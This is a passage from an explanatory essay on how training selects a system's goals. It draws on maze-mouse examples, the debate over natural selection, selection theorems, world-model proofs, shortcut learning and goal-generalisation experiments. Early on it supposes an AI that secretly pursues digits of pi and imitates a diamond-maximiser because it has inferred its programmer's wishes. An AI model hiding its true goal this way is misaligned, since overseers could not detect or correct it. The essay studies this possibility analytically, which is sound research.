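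If ten goals would earn the same score, the metric doesn't necessarily have a one in ten chance of being the goal the system learns. A learning process might find one of the ten a thousand times more often than the rest. The number ten also depends on how one counts. "The corner" could be one goal or several, such as "the top-right square", "the place where the walls meet" and "as far up and to the right as possible".

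A LessWrong comment, *Why would we expect the first thing to be so hard*, describes a case where the intended goal is harder to distinguish from another. A designer wants to build an AI whose goal is to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Instead, the AI acquires the goal of calculating as many digits of pi as possible, and believes that maximising diamond will get it more digits. It might believe this because it has inferred that its programmer wants diamond. As long as it acts on this belief, it behaves as a diamond-maximiser would, so training does not select against the pi goal.

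Almost any goal can score as well as the intended one if it comes with the right belief. A mouse that wanted digits of pi and thought cheese would help would follow the cheese even when the cheese was no longer in the corner. This tie is a little more fragile than the one between wanting cheese and wanting to reach the corner, because the mouse has to reason from pi to cheese. If that reasoning is slow or sometimes wrong, the mouse will score worse than one that simply wants cheese, but otherwise the scores will be the same.

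### Frogs, flies and small black dots

Philosophers of biology argued heatedly about coextensive properties well before DragonGod's note. Suppose that in a frog's natural surroundings, every fly looks to it like a small black dot, and everything that looks like a small black dot is a fly. A frog that snaps at flies and a frog that snaps at small black dots will eat the same meals and leave the same number of offspring. Did natural selection favour snapping at flies or snapping at dots?

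The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini thought questions like this were fatal to the theory of natural selection. In the central passage of their book, quoted in the blog post *What Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini got wrong* (2011), they claim that when two traits always occur together, natural selection "cannot, as it were, tell the arches from the spandrels". Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces that appear beside an arch whether or not the builder wants them, and biologists use the word for by-products of evolution.

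Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument in *What Darwin Got Wrong* (2010) depends on the idea that "selected for" is *intensional*. A statement is intensional if replacing one description with another that fits exactly the same things can make it false. Statements about beliefs and desires are the usual examples. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, and Jocasta was his mother, but he didn't want to marry his mother. Similarly, selection for snapping at flies needn't be selection for snapping at dots, even if a frog that does one always does the other. But the whole frog survives and reproduces, with all of its traits, so Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini conclude that the theory of natural selection can't determine, even in principle, which of those traits were selected for. They draw the parallel with beliefs and desires, noting that naturalistic theories of the mind face the same difficulty.

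*Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) reconstructs Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini's argument. If there was selection for one trait and not for another that always accompanies it, certain counterfactuals must be true, for instance that the first trait would still have spread if the two had been uncorrelated, while the second would not. Such counterfactuals could be true only if there were a mind behind natural selection or laws about which traits are selected for. Natural selection has no mind, and Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini argue that there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on context. They conclude that there can't be selection for one of the traits and not the other.

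Like DragonGod's argument, this one starts from the fact that a process that responds only to success cannot distinguish between things that always occur together. But Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini use that fact to attack a theory about the past, while DragonGod uses it to draw a conclusion about what the selected system will pursue.

### Selection of and selection for

In 1984, the philosopher of biology Elliott Sober proposed a way to separate such traits. There is selection *for* a trait if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully. There is selection *of* every trait that becomes more common as a result, including those that merely accompany the trait responsible. Hearts pump blood and make thumping noises. If animals with hearts replace animals without them, both pumping and thumping spread, but only pumping causes the success. So there is selection of both traits, but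 selection for pumping alone.

Sober illustrates this with a child's toy, a tube with several disks across it. The holes in each disk are all the same size, and lower disks have smaller holes. Inside the tube, all the red balls are large, all the yellow ones are medium and all the green ones are small. When someone shakes the tube, the green balls fall to the bottom and the red ones stay at the top. Colour and size always go together here, but the holes stop a ball because of its size, not its colour.

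Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini reply that one could equally well say that the toy sorts by colour, since all and only the red balls stay on top. Sober points out that they had admitted a page earlier that colour makes no difference to what the toy does. They also object that whether the toy selects large balls or small ones depends on the user's purpose. Sober agrees, but thinks this doesn't matter, because balls win because of their size whichever end of the tube counts as winning.

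Sober argues that selection can have laws even though it depends on context. He points out that gravity on Earth also depends on context, including the masses of the Sun, the Moon and everything else, and nobody infers that gravity has no laws. He gives an example from the biologist Ronald Fisher. If a population mates at random, and sons and daughters take equal resources to rear, a surplus of males produces selection for having daughters. Every child has one mother and one father, so the average female then has more children than the average male. This generalisation is about selection for a trait, and it supports counterfactuals.

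Biologists can also test such claims by experiment. They could muffle an animal's heart while letting it pump, or stop it pumping while preserving the noise, and see which change harms the animal. If two genes always occur together in the wild, in the laboratory they can disable each one separately and then both at once.

The philosophers Ned Block and Philip Kitcher made a similar reply in 2010. According to the summary in the online encyclopedia Knowledge (XXG), they argued that causation itself separates the useful traits from the free-riders. A dark moth reproduces more because of its colour, and no further mechanism is needed to pick out the colour as the relevant trait. Sober also rejects the demand for a mechanism that links selection for a trait to the trait's causing success, because he defines them as the same thing.

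Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini protested that many critics had misread them. In their replies in the paperback edition, they call it "preposterous" to deny that there is a fact about which trait causes fitness, or that science can discover it. Their complaint is that the theory of natural selection doesn't explain what distinguishes the traits that cause fitness from the traits that accompany them. This is a much weaker claim than the one Sober reconstructs, and Sober's definition seems to answer it. The theory can leave the distinction to ordinary causal investigation, as other sciences do.

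### What the causal reply settles for a trained system

After training, the mouse went to the corner of the maze, even though the reward depended on reaching the cheese. The program that gives out the reward checks whether the mouse has reached the cheese, so if someone moves the cheese, the reward moves with it. Reaching the cheese therefore causes the reward, and reaching the corner merely accompanies it. If Sober is right, this means there was selection for reaching the cheese and only selection of reaching the corner.

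The proof about reward functions shows why the property that caused the selection doesn't determine what the network aims at. One reward function selects for reaching the cheese and the other for reaching the corner. An experimenter could confirm this difference by moving the cheese and watching which mice earn a reward. But if the cheese stays in the corner throughout training, both reward functions produce the same network, so its aim is the same in both cases even though a different property did the selecting.

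Two identical networks will make exactly the same choices when the cheese moves, even if they have different pasts. They could still have different aims if aims are defined by history. On some theories of meaning, for example, what a state of the frog's brain is about depends on what natural selection favoured it for detecting. This may be a reasonable way to talk about biological functions, but it doesn't help predict where the mouse will go.

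Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini think that selection by humans is an easier case because we can ask breeders which traits they were selecting for. Breeders who wanted better wool or more milk, for example, also got animals with curly tails, floppy ears and piebald coats. But if we asked the designers of the two mazes, one would say "cheese" and the other "the corner", even though their mice would be identical.

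The corner also differs from the noise of a heart, which can be muffled without harm because the noise never contributed to the animal's success. If an experimenter disabled the tendency to seek the corner in a mouse that relied on it to find the cheese, the mouse would stop finding the cheese. This tendency *caused* high scores in training, so by Sober's own definition there was selection for seeking the corner, even though there was no selection for being in the corner as such.

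These two statements are compatible because one is about which outcome earns the reward and the other is about which features of the mouse bring that outcome about. Similarly, the frog gets its food from flies, and a dot that wasn't a fly wouldn't feed it. But a circuit in its brain that responds to dots still causes it to catch flies, so there can be selection for that circuit. Sober's distinction works well for separating the causes of success from things that merely accompany it. It doesn't exclude a proxy that a system actually pursues, because pursuing the proxy helps cause the success.

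There would also be selection for a tendency to pursue the metric itself. If a system wanted reward and knew how to get it, that desire would cause high scores. The causal reply therefore gives no reason to expect a system to pursue a proxy rather than the metric, or vice versa.

The causal fact does predict the effect of further training. If the cheese moves and training continues, a mouse that seeks the corner will start to lose reward under the first reward function but not under the second. The two runs then diverge, even though they started from the same network.

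### Does the selection view prove too much?

DragonGod also uses selection to explain what animals care about. Fear, play, friendship and love helped the ancestors of mammals survive, explore, cooperate and raise young, and mammals now seem to value these things for their own sake. DragonGod takes this as evidence for *shard theory*, an account of values by Turner and the researcher Quintin Pope. In this theory, values are influences on decisions that are active in particular contexts and that reinforcement strengthens or weakens.

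Turner was reluctant to accept this support. He considers evolution unrelated to the cases that shard theory covers, except that evolved creatures learn mostly from scratch during their own lives. He added that people often use the selection "lens" inappropriately, and that it often "proves too much, too easily". Early versions of shard theory had relied on selection pressure among neural circuits, a focus he had come to see as misguided. He did grant some intuitive appeal to DragonGod's tentative formula that selection favours the parts of a mind that correlated with good performance in the relevant contexts.

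We can't conclude that training in the maze will produce a mouse that seeks cheese just because seeking cheese would score well. The same reasoning would equally show that training will produce a mouse that seeks the corner, or one that seeks reward. These three predictions can't all be true of the same mouse, because they disagree about what it will do when the cheese, the corner and the reward are no longer found together.

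DragonGod agreed that one needs to understand the selection process in mechanistic detail, but denied that the objection applied. The hypothesis was meant to explain why values that served survival, cooperation and so on had emerged, on the assumption that these promoted fitness in the ancestral environment. It was not meant to predict which particular values evolution would produce, which would require knowing more about evolution's inductive biases.

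DragonGod acknowledged that if the selection view lets us predict little about which values will emerge, it may also explain little. DragonGod still saw reasons to keep it. With more information about the environment and the selection process, the view might yield predictions, and evolution does sometimes produce similar features independently. Selection processes also do produce intelligent systems, so there must be some account of how selection shapes what those systems value.

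That last point is hard to deny, but Turner's objection seems right about arguments that go straight from "this would score well" to "this is what training will produce". It also counts against DragonGod's claim that systems can't internalise their metric, because that claim tries to predict which system training will produce when the candidates score equally well. Arguments from selection are more reliable when they rule out systems that score badly. A mouse that always headed for the bottom-left corner would almost never earn a reward, and training that explored the maze properly would change it. But reward alone can't distinguish between mice that reach the cheese every time.

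## What every high-scoring system must contain

A high score in a maze shows that a mouse can find its way through, but not whether it wants the cheese or the corner. Several researchers have tried to make this kind of inference precise by proving that any system that scores well across a wide enough range of situations must have a certain structure.

### Selection theorems

The alignment researcher John Wentworth named these results in *Selection Theorems* (2021). Roughly, a selection theorem is a result about which "type signatures" of agents a selection process will favour in some broad class of environments. An agent's type signature describes its main components and how to represent them (its beliefs might be a probability distribution), what passes between those components and the environment, and how this abstract description relates to the physical system, such as a network's weights.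 A theorem usually assumes part of the type signature and derives the rest.

A proof that all or most optimal policies share some property counts as a selection theorem, even if it never mentions selection. In a review posted under Wentworth's essay, DragonGod compares such theorems to a classic result about sorting. Any algorithm that sorts n items by comparing pairs needs on the order of n log n comparisons in the worst case, because there are n! possible orderings and each comparison has only two outcomes. The proof holds on any hardware. Similarly, a selection theorem depends on the metric and the environments, not on whether evolution or gradient descent produced the system. DragonGod would also drop the word "agent", since some powerful systems, such as language models that have only learned to predict text, don't fit the usual picture of one.

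Many of Wentworth's examples prove that any strategy without a certain structure does worse than some strategy that has it. As Wentworth explains in a companion post, *Some Existing Selection Theorems* (2021), we can conclude that selection will produce the structure only if we also assume that the process can find the better strategy. This assumption can fail, since policy gradients can take arbitrarily long to learn a rare best answer. Other theorems avoid the problem by starting from a system that already scores well and proving what it must contain.

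One early attempt, the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, is famous for the slogan that whatever controls a system must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that the proof shows much less. Under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimises the entropy of its environment must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always responds to the same state in the same way. A device that takes the same action in every state has such a policy, but it would be odd to call it a model. Wentworth's repaired version, the "gooder regulator theorem", also selects for small memories. If what counts as a good outcome can vary enough, the best memory then has to match the probabilities that a Bayesian reasoner would assign to the system's states.

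### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result about agents that can achieve many different goals. Their environment has finitely many states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the full state and can get from any state to any other.

The agent also receives a goal as an instruction. A goal may be a sequence, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence, and n is the greatest depth that the agent can handle. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best that any policy could achieve.

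By a *world model*, Richens and colleagues mean an estimate P̂ of every transition probability. They prove that the agent's policy alone determines such an estimate, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Suppose a transition has a true probability of 0.7 and the agent's δ is 10%. If the agent can handle goals of depth 51, the error is at most about 0.10, and at depth 501 it is at most about 0.03.

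The proof gives the agent goals that are really bets. Imagine a maze with a sticky lever that opens a gate 70% of the time. A mouse must pull the lever ten times, and with its first move it must bet that the gate will open either at most r times or more than r times. If r is 6, the gate has a 65% chance of opening more than six times, so a perfect mouse chooses "more". If r is 7, the gate has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times, so the mouse chooses "at most".

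An experimenter who sees the choice switch between 6 and 7 can work out that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time, without pulling it. If the choice is about 100 pulls, the range narrows to between 69.4% and 70.4%. An imperfect mouse may switch a little too early or too late, so the error bound also depends on δ. The experimenter can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole environment.

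This argument requires long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that when an agent only has to reach a goal state with its next action, even an optimal policy puts no useful bound on the transition probabilities. A mouse that gets only one pull needs to know which lever is most likely to work, but not how often that lever works.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. Even so, the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

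The theorem proves that the policy contains this information, but Richens and colleagues note that it doesn't show that the agent uses the information to plan. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would also satisfy the theorem.

### Two forks that look the same

Most agents see only part of their surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to some of these cases. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead examines what an agent must keep track of to do well on average, even if it acts partly at random and fails badly at some tasks.

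In Nayebi's set-up, every task is a bet. The agent has a history of past observations and actions, and a task specifies some further actions and a possible outcome. The agent bets on whether the outcome will occur, and then the actions take place. Let m be the *margin*, the distance between the outcome's probability and 0.5. Let w be the probability that the agent makes the worse bet. Its *regret*, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it gives up, is then

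w × 4m / (1 + 2m).

If the outcome is a coin flip, m is zero and the choice of bet doesn't affect the success rate. If the better bet wins 90% of the time, m is 0.4, and always making the worse bet gives up about 89% of the achievable success. An agent with low average regret must therefore usually make the better bet when the odds are far from even.

Suppose a lamp flashes green or red, equally often, as a mouse enters a corridor. The mouse then walks to a fork that looks the same in both cases. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time after a green flash, and on the left 90% of the time after a red flash. A mouse that remembers the colour can find the cheese 90% of the time.

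A mouse that doesn't remember the colour must go right with the same probability, q, after green as after red. It succeeds with probability 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) after green and 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) after red. These average to 0.5 for every value of q, so its average regret is 1 − 0.5/0.9, or about 44%. Any mouse with a lower average regret must carry something from the flash to the fork that differs between green and red.

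Nayebi's general theorem allows for tasks in which such cases are less common. Let f be how often the evaluation presents two histories that the agent's memory treats as the same, along with a bet on which they call for opposite answers with a margin of at least γ. The average regret is then at least

f × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

In the lamp example, f is 1 and γ is 0.4, which gives the same 44%. If only a tenth of the evaluation were like this, forgetting the colour would lead to an average regret of at least 4.4%, so a mouse with an average regret of 3% would have to remember it at least some of the time.

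The theorem doesn't specify how the mouse stores the colour, and it applies only if the colour matters in the tasks. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states if its goals never test the difference. For example, if a metric and a proxy always go together in training, training doesn't test the difference between them.

### Opposite aims, same knowledge

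A mouse has to remember the lamp whether it wants cheese, wants reward, or wants digits of pi and believes that cheese will get it more of them. All three mice can have the same memory and make the same choices at the fork, and all three satisfy Nayebi's theorem.

In the theorem by Richens and colleagues, the agent receives its goal as part of its input. One agent might follow its instructions because it wants a high score, and another because it likes to be helpful. If they make the same choices, an experimenter will recover the same world model from both.

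Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study agents with a single fixed reward function in an environment with n states and m actions. They prove that if you start from complete ignorance about which actions lead where, learning which policy is optimal gives you exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The amount is the same for every non-constant reward function over states.

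The proof relies on symmetry. With n states and m actions, there are mⁿ policies, each assigning one action to each state. If one policy is best in an environment, we can make a second policy best by swapping the effects of the two policies' chosen actions in every state where they differ. This swap pairs each environment where the first policy is best with one where the second is best, so every policy is best in an equal share of all possible environments. Learning which policy is best therefore cuts the number of possible environments by a factor of mⁿ, which amounts to n log₂ m bits of information.

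Consider a robot that lives in two rooms, A and B, each with a left and a right button that may move it to the other room. If the robot wants to spend its time in B, it should press whichever button is more likely to leave it in B. It needs to know which button that is in each room, which takes two bits. A robot with the opposite aim, to be in A, needs the same information because it should press the other button in each room.

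An observer who doesn't know what the buttons do can't work out the robot's goal by watching it. If it presses left in both rooms, it could be pursuing either A or B, depending on where the left buttons lead. Richens and colleagues describe a triangle of environment, goal and policy, in which any two help to determine the third. Planning derives a policy from the environment and a goal, and their own theorem derives the environment from a policy and its goals. *Inverse reinforcement learning* derives a goal from the environment and a policy, but it can fully determine a reward function only if the observer knows the optimal policy in several environments. The classical version also assumes optimal behaviour, which Arghal and colleagues list as a weakness.

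Nayebi proves that the knowledge of different agents can converge. If two agents do the same tasks with average regret approaching zero, and neither remembers any distinction the tasks don't require, their memories must match, apart from how they label the contents. The theorem has no counterpart for aims, because it concerns which histories an agent must tell apart, and a fixed aim is the same after every history.

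### Theorems that do mention goals

Some selection theorems do apply to goals. The best known are the *coherence theorems*. They show, under various assumptions, that unless an agent behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function, another strategy would do at least as well in every case and better in some. But they don't determine which utility function, so the agent could value cheese or digits of pi.

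The words "as if" matter because these theorems describe the agent's behaviour, not its internal workings. Richens and colleagues note that one can fit a utility function and beliefs even to a policy that acts at random. DragonGod points out that the theorems also require preferences that never change, don't depend on how the agent got to its present situation, and rank every pair of options. People don't meet these conditions. Financial markets are very hard to exploit, but Wentworth argues that they don't behave like a single utility maximiser either, because they have internal state that nobody can bet on. He conjectures that a committee of utility maximisers describes them better.

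The *Kelly criterion*, a rule for deciding how much to bet, gives a more specific answer. Suppose traders bet repeatedly at even odds on something that happens 60% of the time, and can stake any fraction of their money. Staking everything maximises expected wealth, which grows by 20% per bet, but after 20 bets only about one in 27,000 traders who do this will have money left. A trader who maximises the expected *logarithm* of wealth stakes a fifth each time and typically ends up with about 1.5 times the original sum. In the long run, such traders achieve the highest growth rate with probability one. Wentworth finds this theorem especially interesting because it is directly about selection. It shows that traders who maximise log wealth will come to dominate the market, without giving a reason why anyone should want to maximise it.

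The market doesn't necessarily give its traders the goal of making money. A trader who always stakes a fifth out of superstition will make exactly as much in this example as one who calculates the best stake. If the probabilities change from bet to bet, the superstitious trader will fall behind, so successful traders need to know the probabilities and adjust their stakes. But they could do this because they love money or because they want to impress a rival, and the market rewards both equally. It is also easy to misidentify what selection favours, since traders who aim at expected wealth, the most obvious version of the metric, nearly all go broke.

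Nayebi makes the newer and more surprising claim that competence across varied tasks selects for persistent internal variables resembling basic components of emotion. The underlying result is about *regimes*, hidden conditions that affect the tasks. If two regimes can lead to the same current observation but call for opposite bets, an agent with low regret must usually remember which regime it is in. For example, if its average regret is 2% and the margin is 0.4, it can confuse two such regimes in its memory in at most 4.5% of cases.

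This result constrains the system, but it requires much less than emotion. The proof adds to the theorem about memory the assumption that opposite bets always come from different regimes. If we call the green and red flashes two regimes, the mouse at the fork satisfies the result just by remembering a colour. Nayebi compares the variables to moods and bodily drives that influence behaviour across many tasks, and says the claim is about functional organisation, not feelings. But even the claim about broad influence goes beyond the proof, since an agent could keep a separate record of the regime for each task and still meet the bound.

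The result implies that training can force a system to represent something about its own metric. Suppose the scoring rule varied between training situations, as it might for a language model with several graders, and each rule called for different behaviour. If the current observation didn't show which rule applied, every system with low enough regret would have to remember it. A system that pursued a high score would use this information, but so would one that only tried to follow the intent behind each rule.

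## What decides between goals that score equally well

A mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner can earn the same rewards and know the same things about their mazes. Each training run produces only one mouse, and in the experiment by Langosco's group, the learning process's inductive bias led to one that went to the corner. Inductive bias includes several mechanisms, one of which is visible in the smallest model of the mouse.

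### When one cue is stronger

The two-cue mouse gave the cheese and the corner equal weight because both cues had the same strength. Suppose the corner cue is now twice as strong, so x₂ is 2 when the corner is to the right and −2 when it is to the left, while the cheese cue is still 1 or −1. In training, the cheese is always in the corner. The first rewarded step changes each weight by 0.5 times its cue, which leaves the corner weight at 1 and the cheese weight at 0.5.

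An experimenter then moves the cheese to the left. The mouse's two cues add up to

0.5 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = 1.5,

so it goes to the corner with probability σ(1.5), or about 82%. With equal cues it was 50%.

Doubling a cue's strength quadruples its influence, because a stronger cue gains a larger weight and the mouse then multiplies that weight by a larger input. More training of the same kind strengthens the preference for the corner, since every step adds twice as much to the corner weight as to the cheese weight. By the time the mouse goes right in 99% of training mazes, it will choose the corner in about 94% of conflicts.

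The same arithmetic would favour the cheese if its cue were the stronger one.

### Proxies that win without a tie

DragonGod thinks an imperfect proxy that is easier to learn than the metric is a worse problem than a tie between goals. A system may pursue such a proxy even when training distinguishes it from the metric.

Suppose the mouse's corner cue stays at double strength, but the cheese is in the corner in only 80% of training mazes. If both weights start at zero, the average first update raises the cheese weight by 0.25 and the corner weight by 0.25 × 2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. When the cheese and the corner are in different places, the corner then pulls with a force of 0.6 and the cheese with 0.25, so the mouse goes to the corner about 59% of the time, even though the cheese earns the reward.

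The proxy's lead is temporary for this mouse. Once the mouse handles the ordinary mazes well, most of the remaining learning happens in the mazes where the cues conflict. In those mazes, each rewarded step towards the cheese raises the cheese weight and lowers the corner weight. So an imperfect proxy can end up as the learner's goal if training stops early, or if something keeps the learner from dropping the proxy, as seems to have happened with the language models that followed unreliable suggestions.

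The standard terms for this come from work on image classifiers. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the right label, from its *availability*, how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built artificial datasets with two features and varied both properties. When the features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When one feature was 64 times as strong as the other, networks relied on it too heavily, even though it was right 85% of the time and the other was right 90% of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature.

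For one simple kind of nonlinear network, they also derived, under several approximations, that the network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Here a is the feature's strength and μ is the distance of its average value from the dividing line between the two classes, so a higher μ means higher predictivity. A feature that is right 90% of the time has a μ of about 1.28. The network would be more sensitive to a feature twice as strong even if that feature's μ were just over 0.64, which means being right only about 74% of the time.

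Linear models, however, showed almost no such bias, unlike the two-cue mouse, which is also linear. The difference arises because the features in these datasets sometimes disagreed, so there was a best way to weight them, and a linear model can reach it by giving the weaker feature a larger weight. The original mouse's cues never disagree, so infinitely many weightings score equally well and the faster-growing weight dominates. The 80% mouse is an intermediate case, biased at first and corrected later.

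A feature can be more available simply because it is larger. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square in each image, with the colour of each predicting the label. A standard image network favoured the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. In photographs of birds on land or water, the background influenced networks more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the networks better at recognising birds in the wrong surroundings.

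Predictivity and availability are harder to separate outside such designs. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured the availability of a shortcut and found that it rose as the shortcut's correlation with the true label rose. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) defines a shortcut by comparing how two features affect a model's behavior on examples where they conflict, so a feature is a shortcut only relative to another feature. For example, the corner is a shortcut relative to the cheese, and the cheese might be a shortcut relative to reward.

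The learner matters as well as the feature. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, October 2026) compared transformers, the architecture behind most language models, with plain fully connected networks. Each feature was a row of bits, and the label depended on whether a hidden half of those bits contained an odd number of ones. No single bit helps predict the label, so longer rows are much harder to learn. Paren could also make a feature less predictive by making it indicate the wrong label some of the time.

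With two features to choose from and at least 80,000 examples, both fully connected networks and transformers learned to use the better feature in every case. A harder test had five easy features that were each right 60% of the time and one difficult feature that was always right. With 8,000 examples, both architectures got about 99.9% of the training set right, but they mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it spanned ten bits or more. Unlimited fresh examples helped the fully connected networks but often made the transformers worse.

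Overall, the transformers handled noise better and complexity worse. Paren attributes both to a stronger bias towards simple functions. The comparison is confounded because the transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, but it suggests that different architectures can favour different proxies even when the scores are the same.

### How one feature starves another

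A feature that a network has already learned can stop it from learning others. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term *gradient starvation* for cases where a feature present in every example slows the learning of one present in only some.

How much a system learns from each step depends on its remaining error. Suppose the mouse with two equally strong cues had first trained in mazes with no cheese cue, until its corner weight reached 4. Now the cheese cue appears and always agrees with the corner. The mouse already goes right 98% of the time, so a rewarded step adds only 0.018 to each weight, whereas it would add 0.5 for a fresh mouse. After a thousand rewarded steps, the cheese weight has risen to about 1.8, but the corner weight has risen by the same amount, to 5.8. The gap is still 4, so when the cues conflict, this mouse will go to the corner 98%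 of the time, however long the training continues.

In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) define the effect formally. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i would make the trained network respond less to j. They prove that this happens in a simplified network trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, on two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled.

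Their simplest demonstration uses points on a plane in two classes. In one arrangement, a network needs both coordinates to separate the classes, and it learns a sensible curved boundary. When the points are shifted slightly, a narrow gap opens that a straight line can pass through. The network then separates the classes by the horizontal coordinate alone, which leaves its boundary very close to the data. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard forms of regularisation didn't help.

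A penalty on large outputs did help. It stops the network from becoming ever more confident based on the dominant feature, which leaves some error that learning the other feature can reduce. So a designer can sometimes change which feature the network relies on without changing the examples or their labels. This isn't always desirable. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that starvation can also prevent overfitting if the dominant feature remains reliable.

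### A hundred maze agents with different histories

Most of this evidence comes from classifiers, which don't pursue anything. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young looked for similar effects in agents that navigate mazes towards coloured shapes.

Each agent saw an image of an 8×8 maze containing a goal object. It earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other step. There were 12 objects, one for each combination of three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). Brown and Young trained one agent on each object. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy further on a different red or black object, which produced 96 two-stage agents and 108 agents in total. Each training stage lasted 3 million steps.

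For the tests, the researchers added a new colour and two new shapes, and placed every agent in mazes with two objects. They ran 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs. The agents had never had to choose between objects during training, so they might well have behaved erratically.

The agents' choices were fairly coherent. An agent that preferred crosses to rings and rings to diamonds would usually prefer crosses to diamonds too. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agent would prefer object A to object B with probability σ(score of A − score of B). They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs, and these scores predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze.

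When an agent is trained on red crosses, the colour and the shape always occur together, so it could learn to pursue either one. The agents mostly pursued the shape, but this depended on which shape it was. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses of any colour to red objects, while the one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects to diamonds. Of all the features, crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

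Goals learned early in training persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still favoured blue things and diamonds, even though it had received no reward for either in 3 million steps. Agents trained on more distinct features also pursued more kinds of object afterwards.

When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to prefer that feature more strongly but developed a weaker preference for the new one. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, but valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses. This looks very like gradient starvation, since "go to red things" already worked in the second stage. Reversing the stages could also change an agent's preferences substantially if the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong order effect when the goals had no feature in common.

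### Predicting a goal from a training history

Brown and Young then tried to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their model, which they call *latent policy gradients*, replaces a network of 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers. Let φ be the list of an object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for each of the others. The value of the object to the agent is

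v = φ · Sw,

and an agent alone in a maze with that object reaches it with probability σ(v). The *saliency matrix* S describes how readily the agents learn each feature and how far they confuse it with others.

The model simulates training by moving w in the direction that makes the agent likelier to reach its goal. It also includes a bonus for randomness, of size τ, which stops the goal's value from rising beyond 1/τ. If a stage runs to completion with only the goal in the maze, its effect is

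w_new = w + [(1/τ − v) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The term 1/τ − v is how far the goal's current value is below its final value. If earlier training has made the goal attractive, this gap is small and the new stage changes little. The formula moves w to the nearest point where the goal's value is 1/τ, which is a projection, so training in several stages is a series of projections.

Any increase in the goal's value has to come from its features, and the matrix SSᵀ determines how much each feature contributes. In the special case of the two-cue mouse with the stronger corner, S has 1 and 2 on its diagonal, so SSᵀ has 1 and 4, and the corner contributes four fifths of the value.

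The fitted matrix shows how the same rule accounts for the agents' histories. With Brown and Young's fitted S and τ, and a w that starts at zero, the formula gives these values:

| Training history | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

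In the third row, red and cross add up to the final value of 1.43, just as they do in the first row. But red supplies most of it, because the agent already valued red when the crosses appeared. It even values diamonds more than crosses, although crosses were its most recent goal. If the crosses come first, their value ends up more than twice as high. (These figures illustrate the formula. The fitted model starts slightly below zero and simulates only 100 steps per stage.)

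To test the model, Brown and Young measured the mismatch between predicted and observed choices, where zero is perfect. Random guessing scored 0.368 and their model scored 0.151. The best possible result for any model that gives each object a score was 0.092, but achieving it takes a separate score for every object and agent, which is more than 7,000 numbers. Their model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. When fitted only to one-stage agents, it also did reasonably well on two-stage agents, with a mismatch of 0.185.

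A version of the model that considered only the last stage of training did much worse, at 0.204, so an agent's history matters. But a version that ignored the order of the stages scored 0.153, almost as well as the full model. Order had real effects in some cases but explained little of the overall variation. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet capture these effects properly.

The experiment used one network architecture, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages. The preference for shapes over colours probably comes from the convolutional networks, which other researchers had already found to have this bias. Each agent had only one random seed, though the many similar training histories partly make up for that. In the model, an object's value is the sum of its features' values, an assumption that suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complicated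 goals.

The tests also had agents choose only between objects, never between their goal object and reward. The results therefore show which proxy agents pursue, but give no direct evidence on whether they would pursue a proxy over the metric.

### Is the metric the simplest rule?

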